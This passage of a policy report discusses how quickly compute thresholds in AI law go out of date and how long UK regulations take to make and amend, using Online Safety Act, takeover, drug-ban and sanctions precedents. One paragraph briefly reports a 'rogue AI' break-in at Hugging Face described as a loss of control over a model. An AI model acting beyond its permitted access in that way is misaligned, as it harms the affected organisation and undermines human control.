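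So far, developers seem to be complying grudgingly. The same rules require them to publish a summary of the data they trained on. As enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 of these summaries and listed 20 more as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Many were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its link on a general help page about the Act. Companies may take more care over a confidential notice to officials than over a public summary. But developers who resented a duty seem to have complied late or badly and kept selling, which is a problem for enforcement but not for access.

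Britain could still have more trouble than the EU in getting developers to comply. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a developer might accept a demand from the EU but refuse a similar one from Britain. This objection would be weaker if Britain copied the EU's form, since a company that had already filled it in could send it to Britain with almost no extra work.

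Australia is a closer match. It is smaller than Britain, has no leading developer and relies on American models. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that leading AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce the rules. A parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training abroad could comply through the network of national AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants limits on using a company's compulsory reports to punish it. None of this is law yet. If Australia passes it and the companies keep releasing their models there on the same day as in the United States, British ministers will find it hard to argue that a reporting requirement alone would drive them away.

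## How fast compute thresholds go out of date

If Britain did legislate, someone would have to choose what triggers the duty to report or register, and revise that trigger when it stopped being sensible. People disagree about whether to put the trigger in the Act or let ministers set it, partly because they expect it to last for different lengths of time. A compute threshold that works for five years can go in an Act. One that works for a year belongs in regulations, and if it works for only three months, even regulations will often lag behind.

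Whether a threshold is out of date also depends on its purpose. Labour's manifesto promised rules for a "handful of companies". As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass any fixed threshold, so a government that wanted to cover only a handful would have to raise it from time to time. A government worried that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, whoever trained it, would have to lower the threshold as developers learned to build equally able models with less compute. Ministers have not said which aim a British threshold would serve.

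### Why laws use compute

Developers can estimate compute before there is a model to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this early, if imperfect, warning as the main reason for using compute in AI law.

Compute is also a rough guide to ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. In three Meta model families, each trained with its own fixed recipe, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points on average. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year from all causes, so that increase equalled roughly eight months of progress.

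*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as an "initial filter". Officials use it to choose which models to look at, then use other evidence to determine which are dangerous. The threshold can cover many harmless models, because their developers only have to file a form. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so a reporting threshold that is somewhat too low does less damage than one that is too high.

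### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly by working out how much of the best models' yearly improvement extra compute could explain, and attributing the rest to better methods. They used the formula C = k log F + b, where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from the Meta models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six, a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

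At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples needs 23 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later, a company with 1,000 of the same chips could train an equally able model in 32 days, and it would not have to report the model under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the value of k is uncertain. One family of Meta models implies a fourfold gain each year, another implies fivefold and the newest implies twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They assumed that methods improve equally fast for large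 and small runs, because they lacked the data to check.

Efficiency has not always improved this quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. The table applies the different rates to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

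| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 53 months |
| 4-fold (lowest of the Meta families) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold (most efficient methods) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
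| 20-fold (highest of the Meta families) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

An Act could keep up with the rate in the top row but would have difficulty keeping up with any of the others, which are the better guide because they come from language models.

The rate may have risen since Ho and colleagues did their work. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined data that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. The data show each model's error in predicting text before the later training that makes it useful. This error fell slowly from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. But a developer can also reduce the error by using more compute, so the figure does not measure efficiency. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*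 (2026), the models' measured abilities did not show a matching speed-up, and researchers disagree about why.

### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said these included models that had advanced the state of the art. Outside estimates had generally been higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes training after the initial run, and that Anthropic used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP in many cases.

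California's and New York's laws and South Korea's decree all set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so none of them would cover those Claude models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would probably cover many of the models, though Anthropic has not said how far below 10²⁶ the smallest were.

Anthropic itself probably remains covered in both American states, because their laws apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above it. Anthropic would therefore still have to publish a safety framework, but the laws would not require it to publish a report when it released a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if that model was the best in the world at some dangerous task.

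McCandlish concluded that the threshold should be lowered. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks its training is more efficient than theirs. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that would affect them more than their competitors.

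At the sixfold rate, though, the lower figure would only restore the law's original coverage. An ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when Governor Newsom signed California's act in September 2025 would need about 10²⁵ in January 2027. Fifteen months after that, 10²⁵ would be as outdated as 10²⁶ is now.

McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ figure for leaving the Hugging Face break-in unregulated, but lowering the compute figure might have made no difference in that case. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in fell short of the law's reporting threshold. The act as passed treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

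*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That may be true of the duty to disclose, but a transparency law still needs a trigger, and a fixed FLOP threshold is a highly prescriptive one.

### Ability that the count misses

Training now has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies pace themselves by limits on pretraining error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly while leaving that error almost unchanged.

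*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly identical pretraining error but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than any of them and scored 137. A limit on pretraining error would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

A compute threshold that covered only pretraining would probably have a similar flaw, and would encourage developers to move work into later training. California's cumulative count avoids this by including later training. But it counts every FLOP equally, and for these models the later FLOPs seem to have contributed more.

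A model's ability also depends partly on the compute it uses after training. Many models can now reason at length before answering, and they often do better when they spend longer. A company could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, let it run a hundred times longer on each question, and get results that would otherwise need a larger model. A law could convert compute used after training into an equivalent amount of training compute, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that the conversion rate could differ from task to task.

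Distillation also lets developers get around a compute threshold. By training a model on a stronger model's answers, a developer gains some of the benefit of another company's compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends that should put them 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that lead. If capability rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, closing half the lead is equivalent to having four times as much compute. A company that distilled might then match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This conversion is crude because IFP compared companies' total compute, not the compute used in single training runs.

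A drafter could also count the stronger model's compute. But a company copying Claude's answers does not know how much compute went into Claude, so it could not tell whether the law applied to it. American companies are also making copying harder. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that the company's defences have cut the data harvested by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

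Which models a threshold covers also depends on whether the law adds training runs together. Nesov thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep pretraining a model after its first release and sell the results as new versions. If the law counted each run separately, a later version could take more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train without the developer ever having to report.

New chips also make the choice of number format matter more. Chips usually run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's Rubin chips run it 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. Two developers using different formats on identical Rubin clusters for the same number of days could therefore report compute figures that differ more than fourfold. The regulations could fix this by requiring everyone to convert to one format, but somebody would have to revisit the conversion for each generation of chips.

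### Other triggers

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, combined its compute threshold with a training-cost threshold of $100 million. The Tony Blair Institute paper noted that a cost test spares start-ups and universities, but warned that training costs may fall and that a small model built for a harmful purpose would be cheap. A cost threshold probably goes out of date faster than a compute threshold, because hardware improves as well as methods. Hernandez and Brown put the hardware gain at 11-fold over the seven years they studied, or about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in methods, that is about 8.5-fold a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would therefore cost about $12 million to match a year later, unless a shortage of chips kept prices up. Developers know their costs in advance, though the law would have to say how to price chips that a company already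 owns.

**The size of the company.** Revenue, which California and New York use to decide who bears the heavier duties, is the easiest test to apply because a company can check last year's accounts. Better algorithms do not affect the figure, but it reveals little about what the company is building, and a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would fall below the threshold. A test based on annual spending on AI development would catch that laboratory. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now takes. A spending test would suit a government that wanted reports from the leaders and was prepared to miss cheaper followers, including those that distil the leaders' models.

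**Tested ability.** A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how testers might measure the biological weapons risk from a model. Novices attempt the core steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. A law that covered any model that raised novices' success by a stated amount would not go out of date as algorithms improved, because the danger would be the same however little compute was used to train the model.

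Capability tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues observe that models outgrow most benchmarks within years or even months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A fixed score on a general index soon becomes too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on one such index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the top ten models were within about 0.2 points of each other. If scores rose by 0.55 points a year, a threshold set at the leader's score would cover all ten within four or five months.

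The larger difficulty is timing, because nobody can test novices with a model that does not exist yet. A test of ability therefore suits a duty to register a finished model much better than a duty to announce a training run. A law could apply when the developer expects its model to reach the stated ability. Developers do make such forecasts, and Kaplan says that pretraining error is useful for them. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the company expected, and a small company that had never trained such a model might honestly not know what to expect.

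A minister could designate the companies or models covered, as the European Commission can for models below its threshold. A designated company knows that it is covered, and officials can add another without waiting for a threshold to change. But the minister can designate only companies or models that officials already know about, and much of the purpose of a reporting duty is to alert them to projects they don't know about.

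| Trigger | What makes it go out of date | Can a developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better methods, perhaps sixfold a year | Yes, roughly |
| Cost of the run | Better methods and cheaper hardware, perhaps 8.5-fold a year | Yes, once the law says how to price chips |
| Company revenue or spending | Inflation and the growth of the industry | Yes, from its accounts |
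| Tested ability | Models outgrow the tests | No, it can only forecast |
| Designation | Officials losing track of new developers | Yes, if already named |

A law can also combine triggers. The Tony Blair Institute paper expected that some mixture, updated over time, would be necessary, and for that reason called it premature to fix thresholds in an Act. If a model must meet both a compute test and a revenue test, it falls outside the law as soon as it fails either one. If meeting one test is enough, the law keeps working until every test is out of date, but it covers more companies.

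A more promising combination might use two compute thresholds, requiring any company that had ever trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to report all its later runs above, say, 10²⁴. This rule would cover Anthropic's smaller Claude models, if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, but not a university that trained a single model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher threshold could stay in an Act for some years if the leading companies kept training some very large models. The rule would not cover a newcomer that used efficient methods and never passed 10²⁶.

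### What would settle the rate

The missing evidence is training compute figures and test results for the same models, from several developers over several years. With these, researchers could take an ability from one year and find the smallest training run that matched it the next year. Ho and colleagues had to estimate k from Meta's models, and one company's training methods may not represent the rest. Most developers keep their compute figures secret. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its 2026 models but no figure for each.

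Outsiders with better access cannot publish everything they see. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI systems are helping to find better methods, the sixfold rate could keep rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means legislators can see METR's conclusion and few of the numbers that support it.

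More data may come from two proposals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. In November, a panel of experts advising Governor Newsom recommended making developers disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Those figures would give early warning that efficiency was about to improve faster, but would not measure the improvement.

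A reporting duty would itself supply the best evidence of how fast a compute threshold goes out of date. If developers reported each model's expected compute and later filed its test results, officials could calculate the rate after a year or two. They would need reports on models below the threshold as well as above it, because capable models below it would show that it is too high. A low initial threshold would bring in reports that a higher one would miss.

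Parliament would also have to decide how much error it can accept. At the sixfold rate, a threshold meant to cover models with a particular ability is three times too high after about seven months and ten times too high after fifteen. At the old image-recognition rate, it takes about two years to become three times too high. Parliament could allow for this by setting the first threshold low. If the ability it is worried about takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the first threshold is 10²⁵, then at the sixfold rate it would take about fifteen months before a model with that ability could be trained with less compute than the threshold, though many more developers would have to report in the meantime.

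## How long regulations take to make and change

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a sixth of its previous level each year, ministers have to revise a compute threshold about once a year to keep it roughly accurate. On the timetable worked out earlier, they could lower the threshold in 18 days under the draft affirmative procedure. In practice, regulations have usually taken much longer, mostly because of delays in departments and regulators.

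### The Online Safety Act register

Ofcom's register under the Online Safety Act 2023 is the closest British parallel to an AI register. It lists the largest online services in three categories with extra duties, based on thresholds that ministers set on Ofcom's advice.

Ofcom called for evidence between July and September 2023, while Parliament was still considering the Online Safety Bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft regulations for Online Safety Act category thresholds*. The bill became law on 26 October 2023, and Ofcom advised the minister 126 days later, on 29 February 2024. The technology department (DSIT) then took 291 days to lay draft regulations, partly because of the July 2024 general election and the change of government. The extra time did little to improve the thresholds, since the new minister decided to follow Ofcom's advice, as DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum*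 records.

UK Parliament's *Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions Regulations 2025* shows that ministers laid the draft on 16 December 2024, both scrutiny committees had considered it by 15 January, MPs debated it on 4 February and peers debated it on 24 February. The parliamentary stage took 70 days, including Christmas. The thresholds took effect on 27 February 2025, just under a year after Ofcom's advice. If an AI threshold took as long to go from advice to taking effect, it would be about six times too high on its first day, at the sixfold rate.

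No service had extra duties yet, because Ofcom still had to decide which ones met the thresholds. The government expected the register in summer 2025. Then the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, asked the High Court to quash the regulations. It feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1, whose services must offer adults identity checks and a way to filter out unverified users. Many Wikipedia editors are volunteers who use pseudonyms.

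The High Court dismissed the claim in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) on 11 August 2025. Mr Justice Johnson rejected all four of the charity's arguments but warned that his ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia, according to MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025).

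The lawsuit lasted about three months, but it delayed the register much longer. Ofcom said in its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) that it had considered the judgment and would let companies comment on its decisions before finalising them. That moved the register to summer 2026. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, expressed "deep disappointment" in a letter to Ofcom, DSIT's *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (2025).

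Ofcom sent companies its provisional decisions in March 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). It published the register on 10 July, 498 days after the thresholds came into force and 988 days after the Act became law.

Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* now has 39 entries, 11 of them in Category 1. One entry covers ChatGPT's search function, but not the rest of the chatbot. OpenAI launched the search function eight months after Ofcom gave its advice. The threshold could cover a new product because it is based on a search engine's number of users, whatever technology the engine runs on.

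Ofcom also keeps a list of "emerging" services, which have the relevant features and have reached 75% of a Category 1 user threshold. These services have no extra duties. Wikipedia is on this list but not on the register. If the threshold for AI models were 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator could keep a similar list of developers that had trained a model with more than 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then know in advance some of the companies that lowering the threshold would affect.

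Meta is appealing against the listing of Instagram and WhatsApp on the register, and Roblox and Quora are also challenging their categories, according to Eastern Eye's *Why is Meta fighting Ofcom on multiple fronts*. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told peers that Ofcom would be "absolutely clobbered legally" by rich companies if it took unnecessary risks. That helps explain why Ofcom added a stage even though the government had won the Wikimedia case. Companies on the register must publish their first transparency reports by summer 2027, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, more than three and a half years after the Act.

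An AI reporting duty could avoid most of the delay that has affected Ofcom's categorisation of services since February 2025. Ofcom had to collect user numbers and decide each service's category, whereas a developer knows how much compute it has used and could have to report as soon as it passed the threshold. A register would be slower if officials decided who belonged on it, and companies could appeal against those decisions.

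Demands for information may also be easier to defend in court. On 30 October 2026, judges dismissed challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's information notices. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and the court reviews only whether that decision was rational. The court judges for itself whether a notice is proportionate, but a company must produce evidence of the extra burden.

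### The takeover rules' definition of AI

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 shows how quickly a department can finish regulations if it starts before the Act passes. The government consulted on the 17 sensitive sectors while the bill was in Parliament. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2021, and ministers laid the draft regulations 130 days later. Both Houses had approved them by 3 November, 58 days after they were laid, even with the party conference recess in between. The regulations took effect with the rest of the scheme on 4 January 2022.

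The regulations cover companies that develop AI for certain purposes, including identifying or tracking people and objects, advanced robotics and cyber security. ChatGPT appeared almost eleven months after they took effect. Since then the government has reviewed the definition several times without changing it:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | The government calls for evidence on how the Act is working |
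| December 2024 | A statutory report finds the sector definitions generally effective, with room for improvement |
| 22 July to 14 October 2025 | The government consults on new definitions, including one for AI |
| 12 March 2026 | It promises a narrower AI definition and says it will lay regulations later in the year |

In its March consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK Government said that the regulations "have not been updated since" they came into force, although a minor change in 2025 affected only the schedule on government suppliers. It planned to exclude most companies that only use AI systems, such as those that license someone else's system. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of changes does not include one.

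The amending regulations had still not appeared when Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* discussed them in the second half of 2026. UK Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 All work packages*, a list of the regulations made under the Act, shows no amendment to the definitions. Meanwhile, Andy Burnham moved the unit that runs the scheme from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to Mondaq's *UK Merger Control And National Security/Investment Screening Update* (2026). The move is unlikely to have sped up the amendments.

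Three years after the call for evidence, ministers have not sent the new definition to Parliament, so Parliament has not caused any of the delay. The consultation took twelve weeks, the government took five months to answer the 41 responses, and almost nine months have passed since.

Ministers may reasonably have felt little urgency, since their own report had found the definitions generally effective. The main complaint was that they caught too many harmless deals, which irritates companies but is not a security problem. An outdated compute threshold would more often miss models it should catch, and officials would have to notice this themselves, because a developer that no longer has to report has no reason to complain. At the sixfold rate, a compute threshold set in January 2022 and left unchanged would now be thousands of times too high.

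### Temporary bans on new drugs

From about 2010, sellers of "legal highs" offered new drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 did not yet ban. Chemists could often replace a banned drug with a slightly different molecule. In November 2011 Parliament therefore gave the Home Secretary a made affirmative power to ban a substance for up to twelve months while experts studied it. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert panel, normally recommends these bans.

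The orders themselves can take effect within days of being signed. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) (No. 2) Order 2015* (2015), on the stimulant ethylphenidate and related drugs, took effect ten days after a minister signed it. A later order that year took four days, according to the dates in TSO's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) (No. 3) Order 2015* (2016).

But ministers could act only once there was some evidence of harm. By July 2016 ethylphenidate had been on the market for five years, and ministers had to renew its temporary ban because the council still had not finished its work. An MP complained that the government had taken four of those years to obtain the ban, and called the process "incredibly slow" (Hansard (2016)).

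Some in government had considered making temporary bans last 24 months. In a letter to the council's chair, *TCDOs and ACMD position on methylphenidate-based NPS* (Bradley, 2016), the Home Office minister accepted the council's view that there was no strong case for this, because twelve months had been enough in all but one case. Another exception soon followed when the ban on the stimulant methiopropamine expired in November 2016, and ministers asked MPs to approve a further year while the council gathered more evidence.

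These delays explain why Parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 even though ministers could already ban drugs quickly by temporary order. In January 2016 a minister told MPs that temporary orders were "necessarily reactive" and that the new Act would be a more sustainable solution (Hansard (2016)). The Act bans the supply of almost anything that affects the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines, so dealers can be prosecuted without ministers first identifying each new drug. The bill became law eight months after ministers introduced it, a fraction of the time the government took to ban ethylphenidate temporarily.

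The broad definition made some prosecutions harder. Two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in 2017 in a dispute about whether it counted as an exempt medicine. Ministers banned it by name under the 1971 Act in 2023. They also still use temporary bans, and made another order in 2026.

An AI Act that covered any model above a stated level of tested ability would resemble the 2016 Act, and prosecutors might have similar trouble proving that a model met the definition. The temporary ban may be a more useful precedent for compute thresholds. A minister could lower the threshold for twelve months on AISI's advice, and the old threshold would return unless the reports justified keeping the lower one. This would be quick only if AISI could advise without needing years of evidence.

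### Pandemic and sanctions rules

Ministers can make regulations within hours when they already have a suitable power. At 6.50 a.m. on 10 February 2020 they made rules allowing officials to detain people who might have coronavirus. The rules took effect at once, and Parliament received them that afternoon.

Boris Johnson told people to stay at home on the evening of 23 March 2020, and the regulations for England's first lockdown took effect three days later, at 1 p.m. on 26 March, the day after the Commons had risen for Easter. MPs approved them on 4 May and peers on 12 May, 39 and 47 days after they became law. Ministers relaxed them again the day after the Lords vote.

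The speed led to mistakes. The regulations banned people from leaving home without a reasonable excuse, but did not clearly ban someone who had left for a good reason from staying out all day. Ministers corrected this on 22 April by extending the ban to being outside the home. In May the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 187 charges under the lockdown regulations and found that 12 were wrong, in some cases because police had used English rules in Wales or the reverse. An AI company would have lawyers to check the rules, but a badly drafted counting rule could still cause it to break the law by accident.

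On 31 January 2022 the UK government announced that it would widen its power to sanction people linked to the Russian state. Ministers made the regulations on 10 February and they took effect that day. The Commons approved them on 22 February, the same day that Boris Johnson announced sanctions under them against five banks and three businessmen. The last amendment to the Russia regulations that year was numbered 17, so the government amended them more than once a month on average.

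In both cases ministers had strong reasons to hurry and existing Acts that let them. Export controls are a better guide to routine updates. Britain's lists of goods that need an export licence include performance limits for computers, measured in floating-point operations a second. The latest amendments went to Parliament on 3 November 2026 and were due to take effect 28 days later, on 1 December, according to the government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). A permanent team of officials maintains the lists, and many of the changes come from lists that allied governments have already agreed. An AI threshold would probably need a similar team to keep it up to date.

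### Europe's threshold and America's cyber rule

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, which is roughly the European equivalent of regulations. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can object within three months and can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the text. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their population.

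If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 7 June 2027, the threshold could normally apply from about 7 September, or 7 December if either institution asked for more time. It could apply sooner if both institutions agreed to waive the rest of the period. Otherwise, the European route would be much slower than the British draft affirmative procedure, which could finish on 24 June in the earlier example.

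The Commission has not used the power, so the threshold is still the one legislators agreed before the Act took effect in August 2024. The Commission has less need to lower it than a British minister might, because it can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The longest delay is in the United States. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in important industries to report serious cyber attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues its final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024, missed a target of September 2026 for the final version, and sent it for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.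 National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after the Act.

Congress had set deadlines for both stages, and the agency missed the one for the final rule by at least a year. No vote in Congress held it up. The delay was partly because the rule involved about 316,000 organisations, by the agency's estimate. The American proposal on AI training runs involved no more than fifteen companies, so it should need much less consultation.

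### Where the time went

This table divides the delays into the time spent on regulations before they reached legislators, the time legislators held them before they took effect, and the time after they took effect.

| Regulations | Policy work and consultation | Legislators, before the law took effect | Courts, regulators and start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act thresholds and register, from royal assent | 417 days | 70 days | 501 days, including the Wikimedia case |
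| Takeover definitions, from royal assent | 130 days, after consultation during the bill | 58 days | 62 days |
| New takeover definition of AI, from the call for evidence | About three years so far | None yet | None yet |
| Temporary ban on ethylphenidate | About four years on sale | None | 10 days from signature |
| First English lockdown, from announcement | 3 days | None (votes 39 and 47 days later) | None |
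| Russia sanctions power, from announcement | 10 days | None (Commons vote 12 days later) | None |
| EU compute threshold | Not yet used | 3 months, or 6 if extended | Not yet used |
| American cyber reporting rule, from the Act | More than four and a half years so far | None | Expected early 2027 |

Parliament accounts for 7% of the time between the Online Safety Act and its register, and 23% of the time the takeover definitions took. These figures overstate Parliament's share of the work because they include recesses and days when the drafts were waiting in a queue. The twelve weeks the government spent consulting on the new takeover definitions were less than a tenth of the time since its call for evidence. Litigation took only about three months in the one British case where it mattered, though it made Ofcom more cautious for a year.

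Most of the time it takes to make regulations is therefore spent outside Parliament, which takes up a larger share of the time needed for an Act. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been before Parliament for about a year by December 2026, whereas the online safety thresholds were there for ten weeks. A minister who had already decided on a new compute threshold could save most of a year by using regulations instead of an Act, but that would matter much less if the department took three years to decide.

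Parliament can also pass an Act quickly when the government has decided what it wants and the Opposition agrees. The Coronavirus Act 2020 went through both Houses in six days, and an Act that made it easier to impose sanctions took two weeks in March 2022. This suggests that the government's priorities determine much of the timetable.

These few cases can't settle the matter. A department that expects trouble in the Lords may hold back a draft for months, and from the dates alone that delay would look like time spent on policy work. Ministers may also have tried to change other thresholds and given up before laying anything, and Parliament's records wouldn't show those attempts.

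Those records are good from the day a department lays its regulations, but they don't show when officials first had evidence that a rule was out of date or when the minister decided to change it. With both dates, a researcher could compare every technical threshold that ministers changed by regulations over the past ten years with thresholds that Parliament changed by Act, and see how much time delegation saved. An AI Act could start such a record for its own threshold by requiring AISI to publish each figure it recommends on the day it advises the minister.

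## Whether parliamentary scrutiny changes anything

In 2025 Parliament approved the online safety thresholds exactly as the minister had written them, as it does with most regulations. If scrutiny is only a formality, the choice between the negative and draft affirmative procedures for an AI Act's compute threshold hardly matters, and MPs should concentrate on the wording of the Act. The choice deserves more attention if ministers write better regulations because they expect scrutiny.

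### Rejections and debates

In a 2016 lecture, Lord Judge said that Parliament had rejected only 17 of the 170,000 statutory instruments made since 1950, or one in 10,000. The Commons last rejected one in 1979, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*. The Lords have rejected five or six since 1968, depending on the count. Many of the 170,000 were never open to rejection, because ministers do not have to lay every instrument before Parliament. But even if Parliament could have rejected only a tenth of them, it would have rejected one in 1,000 of those.

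Governments usually lack a majority in the Lords, so peers could reject more regulations than they do. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine occasions when peers voted down motions to block draft regulations, the latest in July 2025. According to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill*, Labour supported no such motion, even on Brexit, for the rest of its time in opposition after the tax credits defeat of 2015.

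Matthew England (2024), in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, counted 459 instruments that ministers laid between November 2023 and early May 2024. About 60% went through the negative procedure and 30% through the draft affirmative. Seven used the made affirmative procedure, and five used a strengthened procedure such as the super-affirmative. The share using the negative procedure was similar in the 2019–21 session, at 65%.

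Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, measured every debate on regulations in that session:

| | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Median debate on affirmative regulations | 20 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Median debate on negative regulations | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Affirmative debates of 10 minutes or less | 37 | 7 |

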